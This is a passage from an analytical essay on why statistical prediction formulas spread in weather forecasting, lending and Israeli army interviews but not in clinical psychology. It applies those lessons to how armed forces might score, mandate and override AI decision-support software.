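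Kahneman said the army later found that the system had led to better assignments, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman*. The army was still interviewing every enlisted man in 1982, when Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar tested a group questionnaire as a replacement in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*.

An army imposed a rule on experts who objected to it, and the rule lasted for decades. But the interviewers were young conscripts who had little power to refuse, so it would be harder to impose a rating form on generals.

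### Psychologists who kept their discretion

Meehl's own profession changed much less. In 1996 Grove and Meehl wrote that most professionals still relied on subjective judgement, despite 66 years of consistent findings against it. Scott Vrieze and William Grove published a survey of American clinical psychologists in 2009. Nearly all who replied said they used clinical judgement to make predictions, and only about a third said they used mechanical methods at all. Surveys like this rely on what people say they do, and a psychologist who calculates a score may still ignore it.

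Clinical psychologists had seen more of the evidence than loan officers had, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. A psychologist in private practice seldom learns whether her predictions came true. If a colleague predicts better, neither of them may ever know, and patients can't easily compare the two. She also has no superior who can order her to use a formula.

Prisons and courts are a partial exception. Psychologists who assess offenders there often use actuarial risk scales because the institution expects a score in the report. They have much the same training as other clinical psychologists, which suggests that the institution's expectation explains their greater use of the scales.

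### What helped the algorithms to spread

| | Scoring | Visible rivals | Who could impose the rule | What experts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Continual since 1966 | Other offices, for a time | The national service | Edits to the near-term forecast |
| Consumer lending | Defaults and profits | Competing lenders | Managers and mortgage buyers | Borderline cases, recorded overrides |
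| Israeli interviews | A check some months later | None | The army | The interview and half of the final score |
| Clinical psychology | Rare | Almost none | Almost nobody, outside prisons and courts | Nearly everything |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and formulas may also have spread for other reasons, such as cheaper computers. The Israeli army accepted formulas with no rivals and little scoring, so authority may sometimes be enough. Scoring alone worked slowly at the Weather Service, which began using formulas for temperature in 1970. In 2026 its local offices were still editing the forecasts for the next few days.

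Scores can also fail to change minds in war. As a young statistician, Dyson studied the losses of the RAF's Bomber Command in the Second World War and found that experienced crews were no more likely to survive a mission than new ones. The command counted its missing aircraft after every raid, yet crews and commanders still believed that experience improved a crew's chances of survival.

### Scores and rivals in armed forces

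Few large command decisions can be scored regularly, because they are rare and their results are hard to judge. But an armed force could score forecasts of supplies, aircraft readiness and enemy flights every day. It could circulate the scores on its classified networks, since only its own officers need to see them.

An army would need to keep scoring the software after adopting it. Huntemann and colleagues found that changes to the main American weather model in 2010 and 2011 made the statistical guidance worse, because its corrections no longer matched the model's errors. The Weather Service did not update the guidance formulas until January 2015. An army that updated its sensors without checking the software that interprets their data could have the same problem, and might not discover it until a war.

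Rivals are a poorer guide for armies in peacetime. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's targeting software and Chinese experiments with AI for both tactics and strategy. An American general may know that China is testing such a system without knowing whether Chinese officers make better decisions with it. A bank that copies a successful competitor can at least see the competitor's profits, but an army may be copying only a rival's purchase or announcement, and the rival may be doing the same.

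War provides more evidence of whether an algorithm works, though the evidence isn't always clear. If one side's artillery begins to hit targets within minutes of spotting them, its opponent will notice. But officers may credit their software for a campaign their country won because it had more shells.

### What defence leaders have ordered

Armed forces have the authority that clinical psychology lacks, and leaders have used it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the American government's AI Action Plan and statements by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, including remarks to senior generals in September 2025, as evidence that the Pentagon wants to adopt AI rapidly. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth authorized and directed the department's chief AI office to make individual units' data available to AI systems.

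The Pentagon had already launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. The site offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian personnel, and Hegseth told them to make it part of their daily work. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters in March 2025. In June 2025 Britain's defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would link sensors, commanders and weapons.

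These decisions can give everyone the software and require people to open it, but they can't make an officer change her mind when its forecast contradicts her plan. Maven's count of 20,000 active users shows that access has spread, but it doesn't separate users who check a map from those who accept a target.

Suppose two headquarters each consult the software on 100 decisions, and at each the software disagrees with the staff on 26. One staff changes 18 of those 26 decisions and the other changes one. Both can report that they used the software every time, but only the first relied on it much. The first may have relied on it too much, since the count doesn't show how many of the 18 changes were improvements.

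The Weather Service's records allow a better test because they contain the guidance, the forecaster's own forecast and the actual weather. Baars and colleagues noticed that the forecasters' errors rose and fell closely with the guidance's errors, and took this as a sign that forecasters used the guidance extensively. An armed force could make the same comparison if it recorded overrides along with the staff's first view.

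An order to use AI can also produce the habit that worried Snellman. If superiors criticise officers for wrongly overriding the software but give them no credit for rightly overriding it, many officers will pass on its output without reading it, and the usage figures will still look excellent.

### Who can impose a rule on a commander

Orders to use an algorithm work best on people low in the hierarchy. A general can tell a logistics section to start from the software's forecast, much as the Weather Service told its offices to start from the blend. But only her superiors can tell her how to choose a campaign plan, and they may have no more evidence than she does that the software would choose better. Algorithms are therefore hardest to impose by order on the largest decisions, where there is also the least evidence that they help.

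Kahneman's compromise may suit these decisions better than an order to follow a recommendation. A commander choosing between plans could first rate each one separately on matters such as supply, surprise and risk to civilians, then see the software's forecasts for each, and only then judge the plans overall. She would still make the decision, and the interviewers' experience suggests that her intuition might also improve. However, their ratings predicted how recruits would perform as soldiers, which is easier to check than whether a plan was the right one.

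Experts also need a role that keeps them in practice. Snellman compared a forecaster who accepts the guidance until a crisis to an athlete who never trains before a deciding match. A staff that edits the software's supply forecast every day will have some idea of when to doubt it. Officers whose only role is to take over when the software fails will be doing the work for the first time in a crisis.
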